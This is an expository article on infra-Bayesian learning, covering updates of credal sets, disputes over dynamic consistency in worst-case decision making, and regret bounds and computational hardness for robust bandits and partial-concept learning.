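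However, the extra mass is the added constant, and the learner decides using the smallest value in the set. A distribution with a large constant is less likely to give that value, so the prior that predicted badly has less influence on the decision. The worry applies better to g = 0, where the distribution that predicted badly usually determines what the learner does.

### A prior over incomplete hypotheses

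Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining several sets. A Knightian mixture puts all their members into one set, without weights. A classical mixture gives each set a prior weight. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and a ticket pays £1 if the next flip is heads. The ticket is worth 20p under the Knightian mixture, and 50p under a classical mixture with equal weights. After one head, a ticket on the following flip is worth 68p under the classical mixture, the same as under Bayes' rule. Under the Knightian mixture, it is worth 20p if g = 0 and 80p if g = 1.

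As Kosoy described it on AXRP, an infra-Bayesian learner has a prior over hypotheses, just as a Bayesian does, except that each hypothesis is a convex set. The value of a plan is the weighted average of its worst-case values under the separate hypotheses:

E(f) = Σ wᵢ × Eᵢ(f).

Kosoy and Appel proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for such mixtures. The learner updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by

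sᵢ = Eᵢ⟨1, g⟩ − Eᵢ⟨0, g⟩,

then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The proof is short. In the formula for E′(f), the numerator for the mixture is the weighted sum of the numerators for the separate hypotheses. Each of these equals sᵢ × Eᵢ′(f), by the definition of Eᵢ′. The denominator is the sum of the wᵢ × sᵢ, so the result is an average of the updated values with weights proportional to wᵢ × sᵢ.

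The number sᵢ therefore takes the place of the likelihood. If the hypothesis is a single distribution, it is the ordinary likelihood, whatever g is. For a credal set, two choices of g give familiar results:

- If g = 0, then s = E⟨1, 0⟩ − E⟨0, 0⟩, which is the lower probability of L.
- If g = 1, then s = E⟨1, 1⟩ − E⟨0, 1⟩. This is 1 minus the lower probability that L doesn't occur, which equals the upper probability of L.

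For the noisy sensor, two choices of g give the lowest and highest Bayes factors against the uniform rival. The lowest is far below 1 and the highest is far above it, so the choice of g can reverse which hypothesis the evidence appears to favor.

Kosoy and Appel interpret s as a measure of how much is at stake. It is the difference between the worst case under that hypothesis if the learner gets everything after observing L and the worst case if the learner gets nothing. A hypothesis under which the learner's choices no longer matter has s = 0 and drops out.

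This answers a common objection to planning for the worst, that the worst is always a disaster. A gambler choosing between slot machines might assign 95% probability to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a fatal meteor strike. Every choice of machine has the same worst case under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis lowers the value of every choice equally. The gambler therefore decides as if the machines were certain to work normally.

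### What ten matching pairs are worth

Kosoy wants the learner to discover and exploit the fact that the real world lies in one of the sets in the prior, if it does. The repeated-bits hypothesis shows how far the update achieves this. Suppose twenty bits have appeared in ten matching pairs. The table gives the factor s for three hypotheses and three possible payoffs on the other branches. In the last row, the learner plays a game of a thousand pairs, predicts a match every time, and receives as its payoff the share of its predictions that are correct.

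| Payoff if other bits had appeared | Repeated bits | Fair coin | Empty hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (g = 0) | 0 | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 |
| The maximum (g = 1) | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ | 1 |
| The share of pairs that match | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 |

The coin's factor is the same in every row because the coin is a single distribution. One mismatched pair would make the factor for the repeated-bits hypothesis 0 in every row, so the update always eliminates a refuted hypothesis. How much weight a successful hypothesis gains depends on g.

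Suppose the repeated-bits hypothesis and the fair coin start with equal weights, and after these twenty bits the learner can choose between 60p for certain and a ticket that pays £1 if the eleventh pair matches. If the learner would have received nothing after any other twenty bits, the repeated-bits hypothesis has no effect on the choice, because in its worst case these particular odd-numbered bits never appear and the offer is never made. The choice then depends only on the fair-coin hypothesis, under which the ticket is worth 50p. The learner therefore takes the 60p, even though all ten pairs so far have matched.

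If other bits would have paid £1, the repeated-bits hypothesis outweighs the coin by about a million to one, and the learner takes the ticket. Now suppose the list also includes the empty hypothesis, with the same prior weight as the repeated-bits hypothesis. Both have a factor of 1, so their weights stay equal. Under the empty hypothesis, the ticket is worth nothing in the worst case, while the certain payment is still worth 60p. The average value of the ticket is then about 50p, so the learner takes the 60p, and would do the same after a million matches. Unlike the meteor, the empty hypothesis affects this choice, because one of the options is safe even if the bits can be anything. The empty hypothesis caused the same problem with best-case likelihoods.

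The last row gives the most sensible result. Under the repeated-bits hypothesis, predicting a match every time earns the maximum whichever odd-numbered bits appear. Under the empty hypothesis, the same plan may earn nothing, because every pair might fail to match. The empty hypothesis is eliminated, the coin's factor is about one in a million, and the learner acts almost entirely on the repeated-bits hypothesis. That hypothesis gets credit for its correct predictions because the learner's plan would also have benefited from them on the other branches.

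## Whether an update should depend on what is at stake

After learning that the ball is not yellow, the infra-Bayesian bettor chooses black if a yellow ball would have paid £1, and red if a yellow ball would have paid nothing. The evidence and the remaining bets are the same in both cases. Critics object that a belief should respond only to evidence, and that a payment the bettor can no longer receive is not evidence. Defenders answer that a learner who ignores the lost payment abandons good plans.

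### Three conditions that conflict

A learner that chooses by the worst case might want to meet three conditions:

- **Dynamic consistency.** It carries out the plan it chose before the observation.
- **Consequentialism.** After the observation, its choice depends only on what can still happen.
- **Free choice of beliefs.** It may start from any credal set.

Consequentialism and dynamic consistency conflict in the urn example. The best plan before the draw depends on what yellow pays. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, that payment can no longer affect the result, so consequentialism requires the same choice whatever yellow pays. Dynamic consistency requires keeping to the original plan, so the choice must still depend on the payment.

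Kosoy and Appel give up consequentialism, while a learner that conditions every member of its credal set gives up dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider keep both properties by restricting which credal sets a learner may hold. The argument also assumes that the bettor cares only about the final payoff for each colour, and a few economists have dropped that assumption instead.

A learner with a single distribution faces no such conflict. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff prove that for such learners Bayes' rule is the only update that keeps them to every plan they made and doesn't depend on which options were available.

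### Using the plan in the update

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper defined a family of updates, one for each payoff g on the branches that the observation rules out. To compare two options after the observation, the learner asks which it would have preferred beforehand if the ruled-out branches had yielded g. If g is what the learner stood to receive on those branches, the update cannot change its ranking of the remaining options. Kosoy calls this the correct update rule and regards the infra-Bayesian update as equivalent to it.

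Gilboa and Schmeidler also found that one member of the family is already familiar. Suppose that every excluded branch would have paid the maximum, so g = 1. For a credal set, the infra-Bayesian formula then gives an event A the value

E′(A) = 1 − max P(L and not A) / max P(L).

The fraction is the upper probability that Dempster's rule gives to "not A". For convex capacities, Dempster's rule is also the maximum-likelihood update. This update ranks options the way a learner would if they had stood to receive the maximum payoff in every case the evidence ruled out, even though it seems to depend on the evidence alone.

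*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives the rule that conditions every member from axioms about preferences, and notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler did the same for Dempster's rule. Both rules therefore have an axiomatic basis, so having one is not a reason to choose either rule over the other.

Fixing g in advance does not give dynamic consistency, because the real payoffs may be different. In the urn example, the maximum-likelihood update keeps only the urn with 60 black balls, because no other urn made "not yellow" certain. The bettor then always chooses black, even when yellow pays nothing and the plan was to bet on red.

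The drawback of using the real g is that the updated ranking may not fit any credal set. Suppose options A and B both pay 50p on yellow. A pays 40p on black and nothing on red, while B pays 60p on red and nothing on black. Before the draw, A is worth 27p in the worst case and B is worth 20p. If both options pay an extra 40p on red and black, A is worth 47p and B is worth 60p, so the order reverses. Once the bettor knows that the ball is not yellow, the extra 40p is guaranteed, and a guaranteed bonus never changes the order of two options under a credal set. This is why Kosoy and Appel need weights and constants as well as distributions.

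Hanany and Klibanoff prefer to keep ordinary credal sets and ask for less consistency. They require only that the planned choice remain at least as good as the available alternatives. Their rule has three steps:

1. Find the members of the set under which the planned choice is the best available.
2. Condition these members on the observation, and note the lowest expected value that any of them gives to the planned choice.
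3. Keep every member of the original set that gives the planned choice at least that value after conditioning, and discard the rest.

A bettor who plans to bet on black keeps only the urns that support that plan. These are the urns with at least 30 black balls, since there are 30 red ones. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule | Black balls in the urns kept, if yellow pays £1 | Choice | Black balls in the urns kept, if yellow pays nothing | Choice |
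|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every member | 0 to 60 | Red | 0 to 60 | Red |
| Maximum likelihood | 60 | Black | 60 | Black |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | 30 to 60 | Black | 0 to 30 | Red |

Their update also depends on options that the learner turns down. Suppose the bettor could also take 60p for any ball that isn't yellow. This doesn't change either plan. But to stay with black, the bettor must now discard every urn with fewer than 45 black balls, since black would otherwise be worth less than 60p in the worst case. To stay with red, the bettor must discard every urn with more than 20 black balls. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every rule that respects the plan and always produces an ordinary credal set has this kind of dependence. The infra-Bayesian update depends on g but not on the list of options.

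### Sets for which conditioning works

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider identified credal sets, which they called *rectangular*, for which conditioning every member is dynamically consistent. If a set is rectangular, combining one member's probabilities for the observations with any other member's conditional distribution after each observation gives a distribution that is also in the set. The worst case for a plan then consists of a separate worst case on each branch. A payment on one branch can't insure a bet on another, so one can safely ignore the branches that an observation has ruled out.

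The urn's credal set is not rectangular. If the urn has no black balls, "not yellow" has probability 1/3. If it has 60 black balls, red has probability 1/3 once yellow is ruled out. Combining the two gives red an overall probability of 1/9, but the bettor knows it is 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the bettor would have to add such combinations and so give up the one fact they know for certain about the urn. With the enlarged set, the best plan is to bet on red whatever yellow pays.

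Many incomplete hypotheses, including the noisy-sensor and repeated-bits hypotheses, are already rectangular for data that arrive in order. The noisy-sensor hypothesis sets the same limits on the next symbol whatever came before, so combining its completions produces another completion. A learner that simply accepts one of these rectangular hypotheses can condition every completion without abandoning its plans.

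The problem returns when the learner is unsure which hypothesis is true. With equal priors on the repeated-bits hypothesis and the fair coin, every member of the set assigns probability 0.75 to the first two bits matching, but seeing the first bit dilates this to an interval from 0.5 to 0.83. A rectangular set would have to include that whole interval from the start.

### Paying to avoid free information

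Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that every way of resolving the conflict has absurd consequences. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analyzed.

Suppose a bettor updates by conditioning every member of a set of priors, must choose one colour without tossing a coin, and doesn't expect to change their mind. Two contracts are on offer, and both pay £1 if the ball is yellow. The first is a bet on red from the start. The second costs a penny more and lets the bettor choose a colour after learning whether the ball is yellow. The bettor buys the second contract, intending to choose black, but then switches to red. The bettor now has the same bet as under the first contract and is a penny worse off whichever ball is drawn.

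A more sophisticated bettor foresees the switch and plans around it, treating future choices as fixed and working backwards from them. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi has developed this approach. Such a bettor would not buy the second contract. But suppose that, before the bettor picks a colour, someone offers to reveal for free whether the ball is yellow. The bettor would choose black without the information but red with it, and so would pay up to 33p not to hear it.

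Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such results come from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. Here the trade-off is between information and commitment. The bettor pays to prevent a change of mind, as someone trying to quit smoking might pay to keep cigarettes out of the house. If the bettor could commit to a plan, hearing the report could do no harm, because the plan could ignore it.

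Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject that comparison. A smoker's craving is a physical fact that reasoning can't remove, and a commitment in a game can change what an opponent does. A credal set is a person's own way of thinking about uncertainty, so they can change it if it leads them to pay to avoid information. The objection is strong if the set expresses only a dislike of unknown probabilities. It is weaker if the learner can't specify a single distribution, or wants a guarantee that holds for every completion, because changing the set would then mean adding an assumption.

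### Payoffs in worlds that did not happen

The objection to dynamically consistent rules is that they let irrelevant facts affect a choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate it with sunk costs. Suppose that yellow pays nothing unless the bettor spends some money in advance to make it pay £1. If this costs 30p, the bettor pays, because the best plan is then worth 67p − 30p = 37p, compared with 33p for not paying. That plan is to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. If it costs 35p, the bettor doesn't pay, and bets on red. Once the bettor learns that the ball isn't yellow, the only difference between the two situations is that the bettor has already spent 30p in one of them.

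One can reply that the insurance the money bought matters, not the money itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that the insurance is also irrelevant once the bettor knows that the ball isn't yellow. They add that it makes no sense to discard some distributions in one case and keep them in the other when the evidence is the same. They think a credal set should be called a "belief" only if facts alone change it.

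The case for the plan is clearest over many bets. Suppose yellow pays £1 and the bettor faces a hundred such urns, filled in advance by someone else. A bettor who always stays with black wins about 67 times whatever the urns contain. A bettor who always switches to red wins about 33 times if the urns have no yellow balls and every time if they have no black ones. Only the first bettor keeps the guarantee that made the plan attractive. The second may well win more often, but can't expect to without some opinion about what the urns contain.

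This argument supports carrying out the plan, not changing any belief about the ball. Kosoy and Appel can accept this distinction between acting and believing, because they don't interpret values after an update as probabilities. But the distinction is harder to maintain for the weights on hypotheses, which look like a measure of the evidence but also depend on g.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to Hanany and Klibanoff's approach on practical grounds. If the learner must know the best plan before updating, they have already decided what to do and gain nothing by updating. A Bayesian can wait for the observation and work out the best choice only for what happened, which may be exponentially easier when there are many branches. The same objection partly applies to the infra-Bayesian update, because g depends on what the learner would have done on the other branches.

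### Who chooses the distribution, and when

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to an ambiguity in what "worst case" means. They describe two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the credal set and wants the learner to lose. In the first game, the bookie picks before the observation, so the learner should follow the plan with the best worst case, even after the observation. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the observation and may choose any distribution in the set that gave that observation a positive probability, so the learner should condition every distribution in the set.

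On this account, each rule is consistent in its own game, and a learner seems to change its mind only if it plans for one game and then acts as if it were in the other. The second game also explains how free information can hurt the learner, since the bookie sees the observation too and may gain more from it than the learner does.

If the set is rectangular, the bookie gains nothing by waiting. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, when there are finitely many outcomes and actions, every choice rule that is best after conditioning such a set is also a best plan.

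They acknowledge that most learners face no bookie. Still, their analysis replaces a dispute about rationality with the more factual question of whether the unknown part of the world could have responded to the observation. Nobody can change the urn's contents after the draw, which favours staying with the plan. If an opponent could change the mix of balls after hearing "not yellow", the earlier insurance would be worthless and conditioning would be right.

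### Whether forecasting avoids the dispute

A learner that only reports its credal set can condition every distribution in the set and leave the choice of actions to others, so its report doesn't need to depend on payoffs. But if it has to issue a single forecast and someone scores it, the forecast is an action and the score is its payoff.

This weather example restates one from Grünwald and Halpern. It rains on two days in three. Each morning a light is either on or off, and the forecaster does not know how the light is related to rain. Before looking at the light, the plan with the best worst case is to predict rain every day, which is wrong a third of the time. If the forecaster looks and conditions every member of the set of probability distributions on the light, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the light is on or off. The best worst-case prediction is then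 a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, so the forecaster would have done better to ignore the light.

The same problem appears without any payoffs. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as forecast, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to sets of probabilities and look for calibrated rules that give the narrowest possible sets. For any convex set, they find one that conditions on a coarser version of the observation. If the convex set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning is enough. In the weather example, the coarser version leaves out the light, and the forecast is always exactly 2/3.

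That forecast doesn't depend on what anyone has at stake, but it does depend on a case that didn't happen. A forecast of 2/3 when the light is on is calibrated only because the forecaster would also have said 2/3 with the light off. If rain and the light always go together, it rains every day the light is on, and 2/3 is correct only as the frequency of rain over all days.

Specialists and Kosoy's forecaster avoid the dispute more completely because they do not choose forecasts by worst-case expected score. Neither method requires information about what a reader of the forecasts has at stake, though a reader who acts on those forecasts may still face the dispute.

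## What can be learned, how fast and at what computational cost

When hypotheses are complete, a learner that acts is usually judged by its regret, the gap between its total reward and that of someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start. If the true hypothesis is incomplete, even someone who knows it can't calculate an action's expected reward, and can only pick the action whose worst-case expected reward is highest. Kosoy's 2024 thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore measures regret against that worst-case expected reward.

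### The reward a hypothesis guarantees

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or "arms". In a robust bandit, which Kosoy's thesis calls "imprecise", each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak describe the game in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. An adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a list that the learner knows. Each round then has four steps.

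1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The adversary chooses a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives a reward, which is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

The adversary can choose differently every round and can use the whole history to do so. It stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified and need not be a real opponent.

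Let v(x) be the lower expectation of the reward from arm x under the true hypothesis, and let V be the largest v(x) of any arm. After T rounds,

regret = T × V − expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward is eventually at least V or arbitrarily close to it. The average can also be higher than V, because the adversary may not always make the choice that is worst for the learner.

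One of Kosoy's examples is a city that chooses its traffic light settings each day. Suppose a thousand residents drive either to the beach through one crossing or to the cinema through another. A cross road passes through both crossings. Each light has a one-minute cycle, and the city wants to minimise the total time drivers wait at red lights. The table shows the best setting under three hypotheses.

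| Hypothesis | Red time for residents in each minute | Guaranteed limit on total waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three roads carries at most 1,000 cars | 30 seconds at both crossings | 500 minutes |
| The 1,000 residents split in any way between beach and cinema, and the cross road carries 250 cars | 20 seconds at both crossings | 167 minutes |
| As above, but every resident goes to the beach | 12 seconds at the beach crossing, the whole minute at the other | 100 minutes |

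In the second row, a third of the residents meet a red light and wait ten seconds on average, which adds up to 56 minutes. Two thirds of the drivers on the cross road stop at each crossing, for twenty seconds on average, which adds another 111 minutes. How the residents split makes no difference, because both crossings have the same setting.

Now suppose every resident does go to the beach each day, but only the first two hypotheses are on the list. A city that uses the 20-second setting has no regret with respect to the second hypothesis, but it would have done 67 minutes a day better with the setting in the last row.

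### Competing with the best policy in hindsight

Those 67 minutes do count under the other common standard, agnostic regret. An agnostic learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do about as well as the best policy in a given class. Its guarantee therefore holds even if every hypothesis anyone has thought of is false, whereas a bound on robust regret then guarantees nothing.

But agnostic guarantees are often unobtainable. Kosoy and Pathak note that simple proofs rule them out for bandits with infinitely many policies, and that for finite classes regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. The situation can be worse when each decision starts a sequence of many steps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number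 of steps. This result does not apply to regret against the worst-case value.

Agnostic methods for infinitely many arms also need the reward to vary smoothly from one arm to the next. For example, drivers may all switch roads once a red light exceeds some length, so the reward from one light setting may not help predict the reward from a slightly different one. Kosoy's approach needs regularity only in how the credal set changes with the arm. Her thesis describes the weaker notion of regret as the trade-off for this weaker assumption.

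A learner can guarantee better results if its list contains more informative hypotheses. Several hypotheses on a list can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret for all of them does about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones. If the list also includes the third traffic hypothesis and residents always go to the beach, a city with low regret must get its average waiting time down to about 100 minutes. The vague first hypothesis doesn't weaken this requirement, since its own guarantee is easier to meet.

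The learner also doesn't need to find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose that exactly 500 residents take each road every day. The city can't tell whether the number on each road is fixed or only the total. This ignorance does no harm as long as the traffic stays the same. If the split changes later, the city will see the change and can revise its settings then. For the same reason, Kosoy and Pathak's learner never needs to learn about the parts of a credal set that the adversary doesn't use.

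### Linear constraints

With very many arms, learning is possible only if trying one arm gives information about others. Kosoy's thesis ensures this by assuming linear hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of equations that the expected outcome must satisfy, and the equations depend on the arm and on some unknown numbers. In the traffic example, the two unknown numbers are the traffic on the cross road and the total of the beach and cinema trips.

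In another example, a doctor prescribes doses of several drugs each month to a patient with three symptoms, A, B and C. The probability of A is a known function of the doses and one unknown number for each patient. For each combination of A and B, a known function of the same kind gives the probability of C. Nobody can predict B, so the hypothesis gives no probability for it.

For such problems the thesis gives an algorithm whose regret over N rounds is of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits, where every distribution is fully specified except for its unknown parameters. When the best arm beats the rest by a clear margin, the regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of N.

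Kosoy found that hypotheses which put only an inequality on the expected reward, rather than an equation, often lead to poor results, even in simple cases. For example, suppose that the arms are directions in a hundred-dimensional space, and that each arm's expected reward is at least the cosine of its angle to an unknown direction. The best arm then guarantees an expected reward of 1. The adversary can give an average reward of one half for every arm more than 60 degrees from the unknown direction, which makes all of these arms look alike. Only about one direction in twenty million lies within 60 degrees, so a learner could try millions of arms before finding a good one, each time getting one half less on average than the best arm guarantees. If the expected reward had to *equal* the cosine, a hundred well-chosen arms would be enough to work out the direction, apart from noise.

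Many natural incomplete hypotheses are inequalities, such as the noisy-sensor hypothesis that each symbol has a probability of at least 0.1. The repeated-bits hypothesis is an equation, because it sets the probability of a match to exactly 1.

Equations are useful only if the learner observes more than its reward. If the reward is the only outcome, an equation either fixes the reward's expected value, which gives an ordinary bandit, or leaves it entirely open. The city therefore has to count the cars on each road as well as measure the total waiting time.

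### Bounds for hypotheses of any form

Appel and Kosoy separate the difficulty of learning into two parts, estimating what the arms will do and choosing well with an imperfect estimate.

Their estimator is a betting market with a bettor for each hypothesis on a finite list. It works much like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, but it comes with a guarantee on how fast it learns. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distances between the estimates and the true hypothesis, averaged over the learner's choice of arm, add up to at most ln(2k/δ) for a list of k hypotheses. The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 19, however many rounds there are. That is close to the corresponding limit for Bayesian updating with complete hypotheses.

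Accuracy in this sense isn't enough for good decisions. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner's estimate is 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it, and the learner will keep overestimating the arm's reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. The total overestimate then grows only like √T.

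How much reward a learner loses by deciding with an imperfect estimate depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which extends an earlier measure for complete hypotheses. For a given tolerance ε, there are hypotheses that the learner's next choice would hardly distinguish from its current estimate. The coefficient is roughly the most reward per round that the learner could lose if one of them is true, when it chooses its arm as well as it can. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In the example with a hundred dimensions, the coefficient stays near one half until ε is tiny, because nearly every arm fails to distinguish the hypotheses.

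These bounds don't determine the exact rate. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound about T^(1/2). But they do show that, given a good enough estimator, a learner can keep its regret on a list below T^c for some c < 1 exactly when the list's coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε.

For linear problems, the new method improves on Kosoy's earlier bound, making it proportional to the number of unknown parameters rather than to the square of that number. Both bounds get worse when the equations only just intersect the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations then greatly changes which outcomes they allow.

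Appel and Kosoy also treat problems in which an action affects the state in which the learner acts next. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their algorithm's regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). If we put rewards on the same scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds S⁷A, which is fifty million episodes for ten states and five actions. Their algorithm also isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same dependence on T.

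### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient learner exists for one family of linear problems. Arms and outcomes are points in balls of any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of the two. The hypotheses are linear equations whose solution sets are not tangent or nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. The learner's computing time is polynomial in the dimensions and the number of rounds T, and its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the √T rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it.

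A simpler version of the learner represents its knowledge as an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it regards as possible. The ellipsoid starts as a ball too small to contain any such combination and grows as evidence comes in. The learner divides the game into blocks of n rounds.

- At the start of a block, it looks for an arm with no outcome inside the ellipsoid and plays that arm. If there is none, it plays the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes inside.
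- It plays the same arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
- If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise the ellipsoid stays the same.

The ellipsoid leaves out possibilities the learner hasn't seen, so the learner tends to overrate its arms. This optimism is useful because an overrated arm either yields as much reward as expected or produces an average outside the ellipsoid, which gives the learner new information.

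Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only like log n. A block that ends in a stretch may cost up to about n in regret. Any other block costs about √n, because its average reward is within about 1/√n of the guarantee. The total is about

n log n + T/√n,

and n = T^(2/3) roughly balances the two terms. For a million rounds this means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of about 10,000, apart from constants and logarithms.

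The better learner adds a penalty to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid and scores each arm by the lowest total of reward and penalty over all outcomes. It ends a block as soon as the average outcome is far enough outside the ellipsoid for the number of rounds played, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. A large error therefore ends the block after a few rounds, while a small one can continue for longer because it adds less regret per round. If λ is the size of the penalty, regret is about λ log T + T/λ, so setting λ = √T gives regret of about √T log T. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T.

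Choosing the best arm is the hard part of the computation because the learner has to maximise a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum. The problem then has a fixed number of quadratic constraints, regardless of dimension. A known algorithm solves such problems to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

Several small generalisations of this family are NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists for them unless P = NP, contrary to what most computer scientists believe. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

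- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope (a shape with flat faces) instead of a ball.
- The equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown numbers together.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. A fast method for that task wouldn't be enough to make learning easy, since there is also a constructed problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

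The result about the simplex matters most for incomplete hypotheses in general, because the possible probabilities of a finite number of outcomes form a simplex, and a hypothesis of this kind fixes some of those probabilities. The hardness concerns how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so a small case, such as one with three symbols, can still be easy.

The problem is also easy when there are few arms, because the learner can use Exp3, a standard agnostic algorithm that runs quickly and has regret of order √T without using any hypotheses. Incomplete hypotheses are therefore most useful when there are too many arms to try one by one, which is also when the hardness results apply.

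### Rules that label only some items

Prediction without actions has a similar theory. In 2021 Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran introduced partial concepts, which label some items 0 or 1 and are undefined on the rest. For example, a spam rule might label emails with no suspicious words as 0 and emails with at least two as 1, and leave those with exactly one undefined. If a partial concept is true, the undefined items never appear, whereas the repeated-bits hypothesis allows anything at the positions it doesn't predict.

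For complete rules, the VC dimension determines whether a learner can succeed from random examples. It is the largest number of items that the rules on the list can label in every possible way. A related number, the Littlestone dimension, determines whether a learner can succeed when items arrive in an arbitrary order. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) explains that Alon and colleagues extended both criteria to partial concepts.

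*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) reports that some partial classes are easy to learn from random examples, yet no class of complete rules with a bounded VC dimension can represent them. Completing the hypotheses before learning can therefore make an easy problem impossible. This is strong evidence for leaving hypotheses incomplete, although it concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution of items, which a Bayesian who trusts a prior doesn't require.

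Learning partial concepts can also be computationally manageable. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) describes a learner that needs only a polynomial number of calls to an oracle that checks whether any concept in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. The number of examples required grows roughly with the cube of the VC dimension. The result doesn't count the computation inside the oracle, which may be hard.

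### Mistakes that the learner cannot see

In Kosoy's ambiguous online learning setting, the learner predicts a set of labels for each item and can err in two ways. An overconfident prediction leaves out the label that appears, so the learner notices the error at once. An underconfident prediction includes a label that the true hypothesis excludes, and the learner may never find out.

Because of these hidden mistakes, the total number of mistakes over N rounds can grow roughly as √N, which never happens with complete hypotheses.

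The earlier list, in which the kth hypothesis requires only that item k always have label 1, can be extended from a thousand items to infinitely many. A learner can allow both labels for an item until it has seen that item 100 times, always with label 1, and then predict only 1. If a 0 appears later, the learner goes back to allowing both. It makes at most 100 underconfident mistakes, all on the one item that the true hypothesis restricts. It makes at most one overconfident mistake per item, and only on items that appear more than 100 times. In 10,000 rounds there are fewer than 100 such items, so the learner makes fewer than 200 mistakes in all, compared with Kosoy's general lower bound of 100.

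If the list contains every possible labelling of infinitely many items, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. For a finite list, Kosoy's √N bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, so for long lists it can be much better than the bound that allows nearly one mistake per hypothesis.

An older problem called apple tasting has the same three rates. In apple tasting, the learner sees the true label only if it predicts 1, much as a cook finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. Kosoy shows that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous problem with the same best mistake bound for deterministic learners.

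Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study a related task in which the learner gives one label and succeeds if it is among the correct ones. They define separate mistake bounds for three kinds of feedback: one correct label, one correct label plus whether the learner's own answer was right, and the full set of correct labels.

### Averaging regret over a prior

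Infra-Bayesian theory often averages the regrets for different hypotheses, weighted by a prior. A list of hypotheses is *learnable* if some family of policies makes the regret per round approach zero for every hypothesis on the list as the learner gives increasing weight to the distant future. Some lists aren't learnable. For example, if one of two doors locks the learner in forever, and two hypotheses differ on which door it is, no policy can do well under both.

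If a countable list of hypotheses is learnable and each hypothesis has a positive weight, every policy that minimises the average regret also learns the list. Because the list is learnable, there are policies whose average regret tends to zero, and the minimising policy's average can't be higher. The regret for a single hypothesis is at most the average divided by that hypothesis's weight, so it also tends to zero. For instance, if the average is 0.001 and the weight is 0.01, the regret for that hypothesis is at most 0.1.

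Critics find this definition odd because it puts probabilities on hypotheses, each of which is a set of probability distributions, but takes the worst case within each set. They ask what could justify precise weights for the hypotheses if the true process is too complicated for the learner to describe.

One answer is that averaging over hypotheses is optional. Many results on robust bandits bound the regret for each hypothesis separately, and one could also use a set of priors instead of a single one. Defenders add that a hypothesis's weight need not be the probability that it is the complete truth. The hope is that the learner's list contains a true but coarse description of the world. One could start with a prior that favours simple complete hypotheses, most of which are impossible to compute with, and replace each with a coarser one that is manageable. One can also regard the weights as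 priorities, since complicated hypotheses take longer to learn and the learner should tolerate more regret for them.

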